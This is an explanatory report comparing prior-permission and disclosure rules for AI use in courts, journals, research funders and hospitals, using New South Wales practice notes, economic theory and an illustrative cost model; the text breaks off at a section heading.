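# Prior permission and after-the-fact disclosure as rules for AI use in institutions

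## The two kinds of rule and where they are used

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many kinds of institutions have written rules on how people may use artificial intelligence (AI) in work they submit to the institution or do on its behalf. Courts apply such rules to evidence and legal argument, journals to manuscripts, research funders to grant applications, and hospitals to patient care. Most of these rules require permission or disclosure. A permission rule forbids a given use of AI unless someone with authority has approved it beforehand. A disclosure rule lets people use AI without approval but requires them to state that they did, usually when they submit the work.

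An accountant acting as an expert witness in a fraud claim may want an AI tool to search several million transactions for her report. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) requires her to obtain leave first, which is a court's permission to do something its rules otherwise forbid. The Federal Court of Australia, which also sits in Sydney, would let her start without permission. Under its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), if she relies on information that AI has analysed, she only needs to say so at the start of the document and state briefly where and how she used the tool.

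An expert could use the same tool and data to produce the same report under either rule. In New South Wales, a judge decides whether to allow the AI use before any output exists, with little more than the expert's proposal to go on. In the Federal Court, the judge and the other side receive the finished analysis with a label disclosing the AI use. The other side can then challenge the analysis, and the judge can give it little weight. The choice between these rules now affects many experts. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a February 2026 interim report from an advisory body for England and Wales, cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role.

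### What counts as using AI

Both Australian courts regulate generative AI, and the definition of that term affects how many people a rule covers. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) defines it as software that generates content, whether text, images, video or audio, typically from a user's prompts. Read literally, that would cover much ordinary office software, so drafters add exceptions. New South Wales excludes tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format, along with ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research software. The rule then applies to tools that produce substantive content, meaning what a document asserts, argues or concludes.

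That line is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a biologist has a chatbot smooth the prose of a finished manuscript. *Science* does not require a declaration for editing that improves the clarity of the language, according to the MIT Communication Lab's guide to publishers' policies (2023, updated November 2026). Elsevier exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but requires authors to disclose substantive changes that a tool makes to sentence structure or organisation (Zhang, 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*). The biologist may well have to disclose the edits to Elsevier but not to *Science*.

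### From a ban to no statement at all

Permission and disclosure rules fall between stricter and looser ways of governing AI use, with bans at the strict end. New South Wales bars generative AI from the content of affidavits and witness statements, though people may use it for preparatory work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that it would not consider applications that AI had "substantially developed", in whole or in any section. NIH still allows limited use of AI to cut paperwork, so applicants have to judge for themselves how much use counts as substantial.

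Permission rules are also used outside courts. Elsevier allows AI-generated cover art in some cases, but only if the journal's editor and the publisher agree beforehand. These rules are stricter the less often permission is granted. The *Science* journals require editors' permission for AI-generated images and grant it only in special cases, such as papers about AI, so for most authors the rule works as a ban.

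A declaration of non-use is a signed statement that AI was not used, or did not shape the content. It often accompanies a ban, as it does for affidavits in New South Wales. The University of California, San Francisco, has added one to NIH's policy. Its lead researchers must certify that AI did not substantially develop the application, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Declarations sit below permission rules on the range because nobody has to apply. Signers decide for themselves whether their use of the tool falls outside the declaration's wording, which can be quite narrow. In its final report of October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The working group said it was concerned with the result of the use rather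 than the use itself, as reported in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

Disclosure on submission ranges from one line to something close to an audit record. In the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer who has used generative AI for a brief must say so on the first page, under a set heading. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, also asks which portions the AI generated, which tool the lawyer used and how, and he requires a certificate that every citation is accurate. Journals' rules vary in the same way. Elsevier's template has authors name the tool, give their reason for using it and state that they reviewed the output. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, also asks them to describe how they evaluated the output's validity. The *American Journal of Political Science* has a broader rule. Its *Update to the AJPS AI Policy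 for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires authors to disclose any AI tool used in the manuscript or in the research behind it, both in the paper and in a questionnaire.

Disclosure on request is an even looser rule. Singapore's courts do not require a declaration of AI use unless they ask for one. If a court has grounds to believe that a document contains AI output, it can require the person who filed it to say so on affidavit. Court users must therefore be ready to identify the AI-generated portions and explain how they checked them.

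Under the loosest rules, the user takes responsibility for the result and does not have to disclose any tools. The Civil Justice Council proposed this for statements of case and skeleton arguments, the documents in which lawyers set out and argue a claim, with a named lawyer responsible for each document. In its interim report, the Council reasoned that AI is becoming so embedded in legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to tell when they have used it. It added that a disclosure statement would lead to further questions and delay, and that naming the tool might suggest responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software. The final report kept to this position and rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

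Another worry is that a stricter rule will have a chilling effect, in which people give up legitimate, useful uses of AI because they fear the rule's burden or penalty. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers predicted this when the council first suggested declarations of non-use. In Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, the association argues that the declarations would undo efficiencies AI has already brought and cause side disputes about the declarations themselves. The association's members would have to sign these declarations, and it offers no measurements to support its prediction.

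Few institutions apply only one kind of rule. Drafters instead choose a rule for each type of document. New South Wales combines a ban, a procedure for seeking leave and declarations of non-use in a single six-page practice note. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's recommendations, which are not yet rules, would require a declaration of non-use for witnesses of fact and disclosure for experts. Lawyers would be responsible for their own documents but would not have to declare or disclose AI use in them.

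Journals have changed their rules fastest. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, *Science* announced that it would treat AI-generated text as scientific misconduct. That same week, Springer Nature and Elsevier allowed authors to use the tool if they disclosed it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*. Other publishers had authors request permission case by case. *Science* dropped its ban on AI-generated text that November. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors must instead note their use of AI in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and provide the full prompt and the tool's version. Large publishers now commonly require disclosure.

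Courts have not converged in this way. The Civil Justice Council looked briefly at other jurisdictions and found no clear consensus. *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian courts and tribunals as still developing separate approaches. In January 2026 the Local Court of New South Wales adopted the state Supreme Court's rules in full (*Practice Note*). Three months later the Federal Court chose disclosure. In November an English judge told expert witnesses to be open about their AI use, in line with the council's recommendation (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

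### When the statement arrives

A disclosure submitted with the work comes after the AI was used but before the institution relies on the work. People often call disclosure "after the fact", which obscures a distinction that matters when drafting a rule. The judge sees the accountant's label before giving judgment, and the editor sees an author's declaration before the journal accepts the paper. The institution can still ask questions, discount the work or refuse it, so disclosure on submission can prevent harm. The Civil Justice Council's recommendation on experts depends on this interval, because it says the declaration should contain enough detail for the opposing parties and the court to test the evidence.

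Disclosure after a decision or a treatment can only start a remedy. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a finding of research misconduct while also taking enforcement action, according to the University of Rochester. It may also rescind the grant, which could recover some of the money but does little for an applicant who lost out in the same round. For a patient who has already had the wrong treatment, a late disclosure explains what happened and may protect the next patient.

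Some harms, such as leaks of confidential information, happen when the AI is used, so a rule requiring disclosure on submission is the wrong way to prevent them. If the accountant pastes records covered by a confidentiality order into a public chatbot, she may have breached the order before she starts writing her report. Although the Federal Court relies on disclosure, it forbids people to enter restricted information into AI tools in breach of their obligations. *Science* likewise bars its peer reviewers from using AI because they could breach the confidentiality of a manuscript.

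Disclosure also requires some record-keeping well before the statement is due. The MIT Communication Lab gives the example of a researcher who drafts notes for a talk with ChatGPT and months later reuses parts of them in an article. She can disclose this accurately only if she kept a record when she had no article in mind. The Federal Court expects everyone before it to be able to say which tool they used, how and for what purpose. Disclosure on request requires about as much record-keeping as disclosure at submission, since nobody knows in advance whom the court will ask.

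### Four settings, four sets of fears

The same rule can work quite differently from one institution to another because different people ask, answer and check. Checking, or verification, here means using evidence other than the user's word to establish whether and how she used AI. A lawyer's certificate that her citations are accurate is useful, but it does not count as verification because it is another statement from the user.

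| Setting | Who asks or declares | Who answers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Parties, lawyers, witnesses and experts | The judge | Opposing parties and the court |
| Journals | Authors | Editors, sometimes with the publisher | Editors and publishers |
| Funders | Applicants, in some cases through their university | The funder, though NIH's policy has no permission step | The funder |
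| Clinics | Clinicians or departments ask; clinicians tell patients | The hospital | Mainly the hospital itself |

Courts fear false evidence, whether invented authorities or testimony that software has reworded until it is no longer the witness's own. In the American case *Kohls v. Ellison*, which the Civil Justice Council cites, an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation. Courts have one advantage over the other three settings, because each side has a strong reason to look for faults in what the other files.

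Journals worry about fabricated references, falsified images and work that is not the authors' own, but they have no opposing party to check submissions for these problems. Some publishers run software that looks for manipulated images or plagiarism, but the MIT Communication Lab notes that no tool detects AI-generated text with certainty. Editors mostly have to take an author's word about AI use, and studies of published papers suggest that many authors who use AI do not disclose it.

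Funders are also concerned about originality, as well as the volume of applications. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* reports that some researchers had used AI to file more than 40 applications in a single round, and that NIH uses detection software. NIH now accepts six applications per researcher per year; only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than that in 2024. NIH can enforce this cap by counting applications, whereas enforcing its ban on AI-developed applications requires knowing who used AI. The US National Science Foundation is less strict with applicants and only encourages them to mention AI use, though it bars reviewers from using tools it has not approved, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*.

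In clinics, the fear is unsafe care, such as a missed finding on a scan or a wrong dose in a summary that a busy doctor trusts. Prior approval suits this setting because the hospital can judge a tool before anyone uses it. Disclosure informs the patient, who can ask questions or perhaps decline, but can rarely tell whether the tool works.

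## Choosing between asking first and reporting afterwards

The choice between permission and disclosure is much older than AI. Economists have studied a similar choice for factories and other dangerous activities, and English lawyers argued about it when printers needed a licence to publish. Their arguments apply fairly well to AI rules, except that the economists assume an authority can see whether someone is doing what it regulates, and it often can't see whether someone is using AI.

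### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares safety regulation, which constrains behaviour before harm occurs, with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. He argues that the choice between them depends on four conditions: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

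A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), works through the incentives. Ideally, people would spend money on care until another pound spent prevented only a pound of expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Someone who faces liability stops sooner because she counts only what she expects to pay if harm occurs, which is the smaller of the harm and her total assets, multiplied by the chance that anyone sues. If she could do £100,000 of harm, owns £40,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued, she takes as much care as if the harm were £20,000.

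A regulator can demand more care than the threat of a lawsuit induces. But Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot observe each party's circumstances and so has to set one standard to fit the average risk. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when parties cannot pay or often escape suit, or when they all pose much the same risk.

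A permission rule is a form of regulation in which a reviewer looks at each proposal. This lets the reviewer treat different cases differently, but it takes more work. A disclosure rule supplies evidence that a judge, an editor or an opponent can use to hold someone to account. It is not itself a form of liability, but works mainly by making wrongdoers less likely to escape it.

Shavell's condition about knowledge can favour either rule for AI, because the user knows some things better and the institution knows others. The accountant in the fraud case knows her data and method far better than the judge. But a hospital that has tested a scan-reading tool knows how often it misses a tumour, and a radiologist new to the tool does not. Shavell's companion paper covers this second case. If parties underestimate a risk that only the regulator knows about, liability leaves them even less careful,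 which strengthens the case for regulation. So prior approval makes most sense where the reviewer has tested the tool. A judge who relies on the applicant's own account of the software does not have this advantage in knowledge.

The condition about ability to pay has to be adapted, because institutions seldom ask AI users for damages. They reject the paper, withdraw the grant or refer the lawyer to a regulator. The limit on these penalties works like limited assets in Shavell's model. A researcher can lose her career over a fabricated result, but the penalty is no greater if the result leads doctors to give thousands of patients the wrong treatment.

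AI use fits the theory worst on the third condition, escape. In Shavell's model, everyone who takes part in a regulated activity has met the standard. That assumption is reasonable for a factory chimney, which an inspector can measure. But a lawyer who would break a disclosure rule by hiding her AI use can just as easily use AI without asking permission, so a permission rule has the same weakness. Permission has a real advantage only where the institution controls access to the tool. A hospital, for example, decides which software runs on its scanners but has much less control over the chatbot on a doctor's phone.

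The best evidence on the administrative cost of requiring permission comes from medical and social research. American universities and hospitals run institutional review boards, committees that must approve studies involving human subjects before they start. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites a fairly modest research programme that spent 17% of its budget on dealing with its board. At Northwestern University, the office that handles these approvals grew from two professionals in the late 1990s to 25, plus 20 administrative staff, in about a decade. Boards that reviewed the same protocol also disagreed widely about what researchers should tell their subjects. Reviewing AI use may be simpler than reviewing a clinical trial, but this evidence suggests that a permission procedure may not stay small or consistent.

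Shavell usually favours using both regulation and liability. If liability also applies, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the riskier parties will do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing only when parties are so unlikely to be sued or to pay that it no longer motivates them. An institution could apply this by requiring permission for a narrow class of uses and disclosure for the rest. The Federal Court of Australia comes close to this by pairing disclosure with its ban on entering restricted information.

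### The case against licensing

An English statute of 1662 required printers to obtain a licence before they published. The system lasted, with one break, until Parliament let it expire in 1694. The jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*). He thought this liberty was compatible with punishing a libel after it appeared, by a fine or even corporal punishment. Lawyers call a rule that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and many still regard it as worse than a penalty afterwards.

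An AI permission rule is much milder than press licensing. If a court refuses an accountant permission to use AI, she can still search the transactions by other means and reach the same conclusions in her report. Blackstone objected that licensing let one man's prejudices decide what everyone else could publish, but that objection is weak when the question is whether software misreads invoices.

Other problems with licensing do carry over. The reviewer has to rely on a prediction because there is no output yet. Delay can amount to refusal, since an expert whose report is due in three weeks cannot wait four for an answer. If the reviewer approves a use that goes wrong, people will find out, but if he refuses one that would have gone well, probably nobody will. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point to the same imbalance in the regulation of medical research, where an injured subject is easy to identify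 but the people a suppressed study would have saved are not. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse too often.

Punishing people afterwards can silence them too. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone* notes that kings had long silenced dissenters with the libel laws that Blackstone accepted. A disclosure rule that treats a badly worded statement as misconduct could likewise deter people from using AI, even if nobody has to apply for permission. The chilling effect depends on the penalty and the clarity of the rule, as well as on whether users have to speak before or after they use AI.

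### Whether anyone uses the statement

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two American law professors, make the best-known general case against disclosure. They study mandated disclosure, in which the law requires one party to give another standard information to help with a decision, as lenders do for borrowers and doctors for patients. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

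Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure succeeds only if three parties do their part, and that all three rarely do. Lawmakers must choose the right information, disclosers must supply it in a usable form, and recipients must read it, understand it and act on it. Lawmakers tend to require too much, because they add an item after each new scandal and nothing prompts them to remove one. Disclosers who face a vague rule protect themselves by disclosing everything. Recipients then have more statements than they can read, and each new one leaves less attention for the others. Even short and important warnings can fail. American police must tell suspects in custody that they have a right to remain silent, yet by the estimates that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 78% to 96% of suspects waive their rights.

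Some of this applies to AI statements. If authors cannot tell which edits count as substantive, the cautious ones will put the same sentence about AI in every manuscript, and editors will learn little from it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that people who have disclosed a conflict of interest may then feel free to act on it. Similarly, an author who has declared her use of a chatbot might leave readers to find its mistakes. The Civil Justice Council has a similar worry about lawyers who name their tools.

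But their main examples involve borrowers, patients and suspects, who face an unfamiliar decision and often deal with a more experienced party. Most AI statements go to judges, editors and funders, who make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that very simple information can help. The objection is therefore much stronger against a hospital form telling patients about AI than against an expert's statement to the Federal Court.

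AI statements also resemble tax returns, because the person under the rule reports to the authority that enforces it. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, defends disclosure by pointing to tax returns, without which modern governments could hardly raise money. AI statements are harder to check, however, because a tax office can compare a return with an employer's records and an editor has nothing similar. Orts adds that having to report can make a firm examine its own conduct. Similarly, a researcher may validate a chatbot's output because she has to describe how she did it, even if no editor reads her description.

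In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their criticism but rejects their proposed presumption against disclosure. He wants regulators to test which disclosures work, and uses restaurant hygiene grades to show why. When Los Angeles made restaurants display their grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. A later study found no health benefit from similar grades in San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score at later inspections.

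The grades could only be as reliable as the inspections they were based on. Usually nobody checks a statement about AI use, so the reader may not be able to tell whether it is accurate, false or too vague to use.

Bubb also argues that disclosure can change behaviour without informing anyone. In one study he describes, posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut the average calories per purchase by 6%, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. The posted numbers may just have made people think about calories. An AI label might likewise lead an editor to mark down a paper without checking whether the AI made it worse. This is one way a disclosure penalty could arise, where people are trusted less or marked lower for saying they used AI.

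### Putting a cost on each rule

A simple model can combine several of these arguments. It estimates the average cost of each AI use that somebody contemplates, including the uses that people abandon because of the rule. The two formulas are:

Permission: *kb* + (1 − *k*)[*mc* + *qh*(1 − *mp*)]

Disclosure: *kb* + (1 − *k*)[*se* + *qh*(1 − *svr*)]

The first term is the benefit lost when people give up on AI. For those who go ahead, the bracket adds the burden of complying with the rule to the expected harm that the rule fails to prevent. People who go ahead without asking or disclosing avoid that burden, but the rule doesn't reduce the harm they cause. All the figures in this table are invented.

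| Symbol | Meaning | Permission | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | Share of contemplated uses that people abandon | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *b* | Benefit of a use | £400 | £400 |
| *q* | Chance that a use causes harm | 2% | 2% |
| *h* | Size of the harm | Varies | Varies |
| *m* | Share of those going ahead who ask | 0.6 | – |
| *c* | Cost of an application, to both sides | £600 | – |
| *p* | Chance that review stops the harm | 0.8 | – |
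| *s* | Share of those going ahead who disclose | – | 0.6 |
| *e* | Cost of disclosing | – | £30 |
| *v* | Chance that someone acts on the statement | – | 0.5 |
| *r* | Share of the harm still avoidable by then | – | 0.9 |

Suppose the harm would be £20,000. Under the permission rule, half the users give up a £400 benefit, an average loss of £200 across all users. For those who go ahead, applications cost an average of £360 each, and review reduces expected harm from £400 to £208. Those two costs total £568 for each user who goes ahead, or £284 averaged across all users. Adding the £200 in lost benefit gives £484 for each contemplated use. The same calculation for disclosure gives about £319, made up of £40 in lost benefit, £16 for writing statements and £263 in remaining harm.

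If the harm is £200,000, permission becomes cheaper than disclosure, costing about £1,420 rather than about £2,684. The two rules cost the same when the harm is about £41,000.

The break-even point depends little on how many people ask for permission. If *m* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the break-even point moves only slightly, to about £43,000. With fewer applications, review prevents less harm but also costs less, and near the break-even point these effects almost cancel out. At £200,000, the added harm outweighs the savings and the cost of permission rises to £1,940, which is still well below the cost of disclosure.

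Permission remains cheaper there because it works mostly by making people give up AI. With no rule and no abandoned uses, expected harm at this level would be £4,000 per contemplated use. With *m* at 0.6, permission prevents £2,960 of that harm, £2,000 because people give up and £960 through review. The people who give up include those whose use would have been safe.

A ban that everyone obeyed would cost £400 per contemplated use, however large the harm, because the only loss would be the benefit of the use. With these figures, disclosure is the cheapest of the three rules when the harm is below about £26,000, and a ban is the cheapest above that. Permission is never the cheapest, because each application costs more than the use is worth.

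This changes with standing permission, which is approval given once for a defined class of actions. If one £600 application covered 20 uses, the cost per use would be £30. With everything else unchanged, permission would then be the cheapest rule for harms between about £19,000 and £37,000. A hospital can spread the cost this way by approving a tool for a whole department, but an expert who seeks permission for a single report usually can't.

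### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm is usually the best reason to make people ask first. In the model, *r* measures how much of the harm a disclosure can still prevent. It may be high for an expert's report, but it is close to zero for confidential records that someone has pasted into a public chatbot.

Irreversibility matters mainly when the harm is large. Setting *r* to zero in the example lowers the break-even point from about £41,000 to £25,000, so permission becomes worthwhile for smaller harms than before. Disclosure is still the better choice when the stakes are low. For an irreversible harm of £5,000, disclosure costs about £146 and permission £406.

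The argument also holds only if a permission rule would stop the harm. Someone who pastes confidential records into a chatbot without thinking is unlikely to apply for permission first, so blocking the website or supplying a secure tool may well do more good than either rule. Refusing or delaying permission can cause permanent harm too. A researcher who waits for approval may miss a grant deadline, and a patient's tumour may go unnoticed while the hospital reviews a tool that would have found it.

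### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is probably the effect of each rule on how much care users take. It gives *q* the same value under both rules, although in Shavell's theory the main purpose of liability is to make people more careful. If having to sign a statement halved the chance of harm, disclosure would cost about £1,370 when the harm is £200,000, slightly less than permission at £1,420. An expert who expects cross-examination about her AI use might well become that much more careful, but an author who expects nobody to read her statement probably wouldn't.

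The model also treats all uses and users as alike. But the people who give up AI because of a rule may be the conscientious ones, who would have checked its output anyway, while careless users carry on without asking. Permission would then prevent less harm than the formula suggests. Uses also differ in value and risk, and a good reviewer would approve the valuable ones and refuse the dangerous ones. This is the main advantage of permission over a ban, but it does not appear in the model because every use has the same benefit and risk. The model also leaves out the benefit lost when a reviewer refuses a safe use.

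The £30 cost of disclosing covers only the time it takes to write the statement. If authors also suffer a disclosure penalty, *e* could be much higher, and *s* would probably fall as people learned not to disclose. The model also adds up everyone's costs regardless of who pays them. A large law firm can afford a £600 application far more easily than someone representing himself, and the person whom the AI harms may be neither the user nor the reviewer.

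*k* may be the hardest of these values for an institution to estimate from its own files. Applications and statements record how people use AI, but people who give up because of the rule usually leave no record. Researchers have measured this kind of deterrence much less often than disclosure. Yet if requiring permission deterred only as many people as requiring disclosure does, the break-even point would rise from about £41,000 to about £81,000.

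## Running a permission procedure: expert reports in New South Wales courts

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has required permission for AI use in expert reports since 3 February 2025, when Practice Note SC Gen 23, issued by Chief Justice Andrew Bell, came into force. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the note "as it may from time to time be amended", and the Local Court of New South Wales uses the same wording, so any change the Supreme Court makes applies in all three courts. An expert who wants to use AI for a report in a small Local Court claim therefore needs the same application as one in a very large commercial case. The state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal also requires permission for AI-generated content in expert reports, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI guidance issued by Australia’s New South Wales tribunal*.

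### Four rules in one note

Besides its ban, leave requirement and declaration of non-use, the note makes authors check their citations. Which rule applies depends on the material.

| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Affidavits, witness statements and character references | Ban on AI-generated content, with a declaration of non-use |
| Exhibits that a witness prepares for the case | The same, unless the court gives leave in an exceptional case |
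| Expert reports | Leave before AI drafts or prepares any part |
| Written submissions | No leave needed, but the author must confirm the citations |
| Protected material, such as subpoenaed documents | Ban on entering it into AI tools, unless the tool meets three conditions |

The ban on AI in witness evidence covers wording as well as facts. Nobody may use AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness says, because an affidavit should reflect the witness's own knowledge. Lawyers may still use it for preparatory work, such as building a chronology before they interview the witness. The declaration of non-use goes in the affidavit itself and does not have to cover exhibits that were not created for the case, such as an old invoice.

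The rule for submissions is the lightest, perhaps because the other side can look up every case cited. An author who used AI must state in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and may not rely solely on generative AI to check them. The note calls this verification, although it depends on the author's word.

Protected material includes documents that someone was compelled to produce and information under a suppression order. The lawyer running the case may allow its use without asking a judge if she is satisfied that it will stay in a controlled system under confidentiality terms, will be used only for that case, and will not be used to train the model.

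The first version of the note, from November 2024, was stricter. That month, the Land and Environment Court issued a closely matching note, which barred protected material from every generative AI program and did not let authors use AI to check citations. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*, Bell said at a December briefing that the restrictions would apply even to closed tools that law firms had built for themselves. *AI ban in NSW courtrooms bends to pressure* (Neilson, 2025) reports that lawyers questioned the blanket ban on protected material and that the Chief Justice relaxed it before the note took effect. The Supreme Court of NSW's *AI Practice Note* (2025) describes these amendments as minor and mentions matching changes to the state's civil procedure rules, but experts still had to seek leave.

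### Applying for leave

The accountant in the fraud claim wants to use an AI tool to search several million transactions. Searching very large data sets is one of the note's examples of how an expert might use AI, along with statistical analysis and the analysis of sound, graphics or video. Her instructing lawyer must first tell her about the note. The lawyer must also deal with the ban on protected material, because the other side may have been compelled to hand over some of the records.

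Her application to the court must then identify:

1. The proposed use. She might propose to have the tool flag payments that resemble those in ten known fraudulent invoices.
2. The program and its version, and whether it is closed-source or open-source or has privacy or confidentiality settings.
3. The benefit. She might estimate that the tool would save six weeks of manual sorting.
4. The documents she proposes to give the tool.

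The second item uses a poor test of privacy. Anyone can inspect the code of open-source software, but that does not determine where the user's data go. An open-source model on the accountant's own computer may keep the records more private than a closed-source chatbot that sends them to its supplier. An institution copying this procedure would do better to ask who receives the data, how long they keep it and whether they train models on it.

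The note contains no test for granting leave to an expert. It allows leave for exhibits only in exceptional cases, but has no such limit for expert reports. It also sets no deadline for a decision and does not require applicants to supply evidence of how often the tool makes mistakes.

If the judge grants leave, the accountant must mark the parts of her report that she prepared with AI or that draw on its output, and name the program and version. She must also keep a record of how she used the tool and annex it to the report. The record might include her prompts, the default values and any variables she set. The court can excuse her from this duty, for example if the record would be too long, which is quite likely for a tool that works through millions of transactions. If her profession has a code of practice that covers AI, she must say so and annex the code.

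The procedure differs for certain professional negligence and work injury claims, where the expert may write the report before the case has begun and so before anyone can apply for leave. The party instead seeks leave to rely on the finished report at the first directions hearing, where the judge sets the timetable. This is closer to a disclosure rule, except that the judge can reject the report. The judge can look at what the tool produced, but the party has already paid for a report it may not be able to use.

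### Uses that need no leave

The note's exclusions for spelling, transcription, legal research and similar tools depend on what a tool does, so a single product could be exempt for one task and regulated for another. An ordinary search engine is exempt if it only lists websites, but not if it also writes what the note calls an "apparently personalised textual answer". Software that searches legislation and judgments is also exempt, yet the Supreme Court of New South Wales lists two legal research products, Lexis Advance AI and Westlaw Precision, as examples of generative AI.

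Statistics packages raise the same problem. Suppose an economist estimates lost profits with a package that has a built-in AI assistant. She can run an ordinary regression, which fits a line to her data, without leave, because the program does not create new content from a body of training material. If the assistant writes the paragraph interpreting the results, she clearly needs leave. Her position is less clear if the assistant writes the code for the regression and she checks and runs it herself. Her report then contains no AI-written text, but the leave requirement applies to using AI to "draft or prepare" any part of the report, and statistical analysis is among the note's examples, so she would be safer applying for leave.

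An expert might also use an AI summary only to decide what to read. For example, an engineer might receive 4,000 pages of site records, ask a chatbot to summarise them, and then read and cite only the originals that look important. The note lets people use AI to summarise documents. Its exception for preparatory work also extends to any document that sets out a witness's opinion, which arguably includes an expert report. On that reading the engineer needs no leave, but the exception appears among the rules on witness evidence, and the rules on expert reports do not repeat it. If the summary omits a failed inspection, the engineer may never read the page that records it and so form a wrong opinion, even though he wrote every word of his report. A clearer rule would state whether an expert needs leave when AI affects what the expert reads but not what the expert writes.

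### Few signs of anyone applying

There seem to be no published rulings on whether to grant leave to an expert under the note. Judges may have decided some applications without publishing reasons, as they often do when they settle procedural questions at a hearing. Even so, the absence of published rulings is surprising for a rule that several courts apply.

Perhaps few experts want to use AI for work that needs leave. The Civil Justice Council cited a survey in which 20% of expert witnesses had used AI in that role, so there is probably some demand if New South Wales experts are similar. But some of that use may have been transcription or other work that the note exempts. Experts may also read the rule narrowly and decide that their use does not count as preparing content.

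The rule may be deterring them instead. An expert who can do the work by hand has little reason to risk a refusal, especially if the client pays for the extra hours. The penalties could also be severe. The note specifies none, but Lawyers Weekly's account of the December briefing mentions contempt of court and the exclusion of material.

Experts may instead be using AI without asking. *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout* (2025), from the University of New South Wales's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, draws on 520 cases in which official records note suspected or confirmed AI use. People without lawyers account for over 78% of the Australian cases, and lawyers and others, including expert witnesses, account for the rest. The data set does not measure how much AI use went unnoticed. An invented case citation is easy to spot once someone looks it up, but a competent AI analysis of bank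 records may look just like the expert's own.

In the model from the previous section, an absence of applications could mean that *k* is large and experts give up AI, or that *m* is small and they use it without asking. In the first case, the rule prevents the harm but also loses the benefit, while in the second it prevents almost nothing. The court could easily narrow the possibilities by publishing how many applications it receives and grants, but it would still need an anonymous survey to find out whether experts are avoiding AI or hiding their use of it.

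### The review

The Chief Justice invited the profession on 17 November 2025 to comment on the note by 18 December (Bell (2025), in *Use of Generative AI*). In a speech to the state's Law Society the following February, he said the submissions were diverse and some were very useful. He expected the note to remain "broadly unchanged" and an updated version to appear in March (Bell (2026), in *The year that was*).

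No updated version of the note seems to have appeared. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules, still listed the note as under review on 9 June 2026. In September, Williams and colleagues described the leave requirement in its original form.

The Chief Justice's summary does not make clear how many submissions opposed the requirement. According to LSJ's *The latest developments in law reform advocacy August 2025* (2025), the Law Society of New South Wales had told an earlier consultation, on the Federal Court's rules, that practitioners generally favoured a hybrid model built on guiding principles. That suggests some discomfort with detailed rules, but the Society also acknowledged that its members disagreed about how prescriptive a court should be.

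The Chief Justice has not changed his position much. In August 2025 he told the Australian Bar Association that he was "unapologetic" about taking a more cautious approach than other jurisdictions, though he accepted that better technology might resolve some of his concerns (Neilson (2025), in *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*). A year later he still called his view "cautious and conservative" (Bell (2026), in *The Legal Profession in Transition*). In the same speech he quoted Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, who had argued two weeks earlier that lawyers and judges "have no choice" but to embrace AI.

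### Whose reasoning it is

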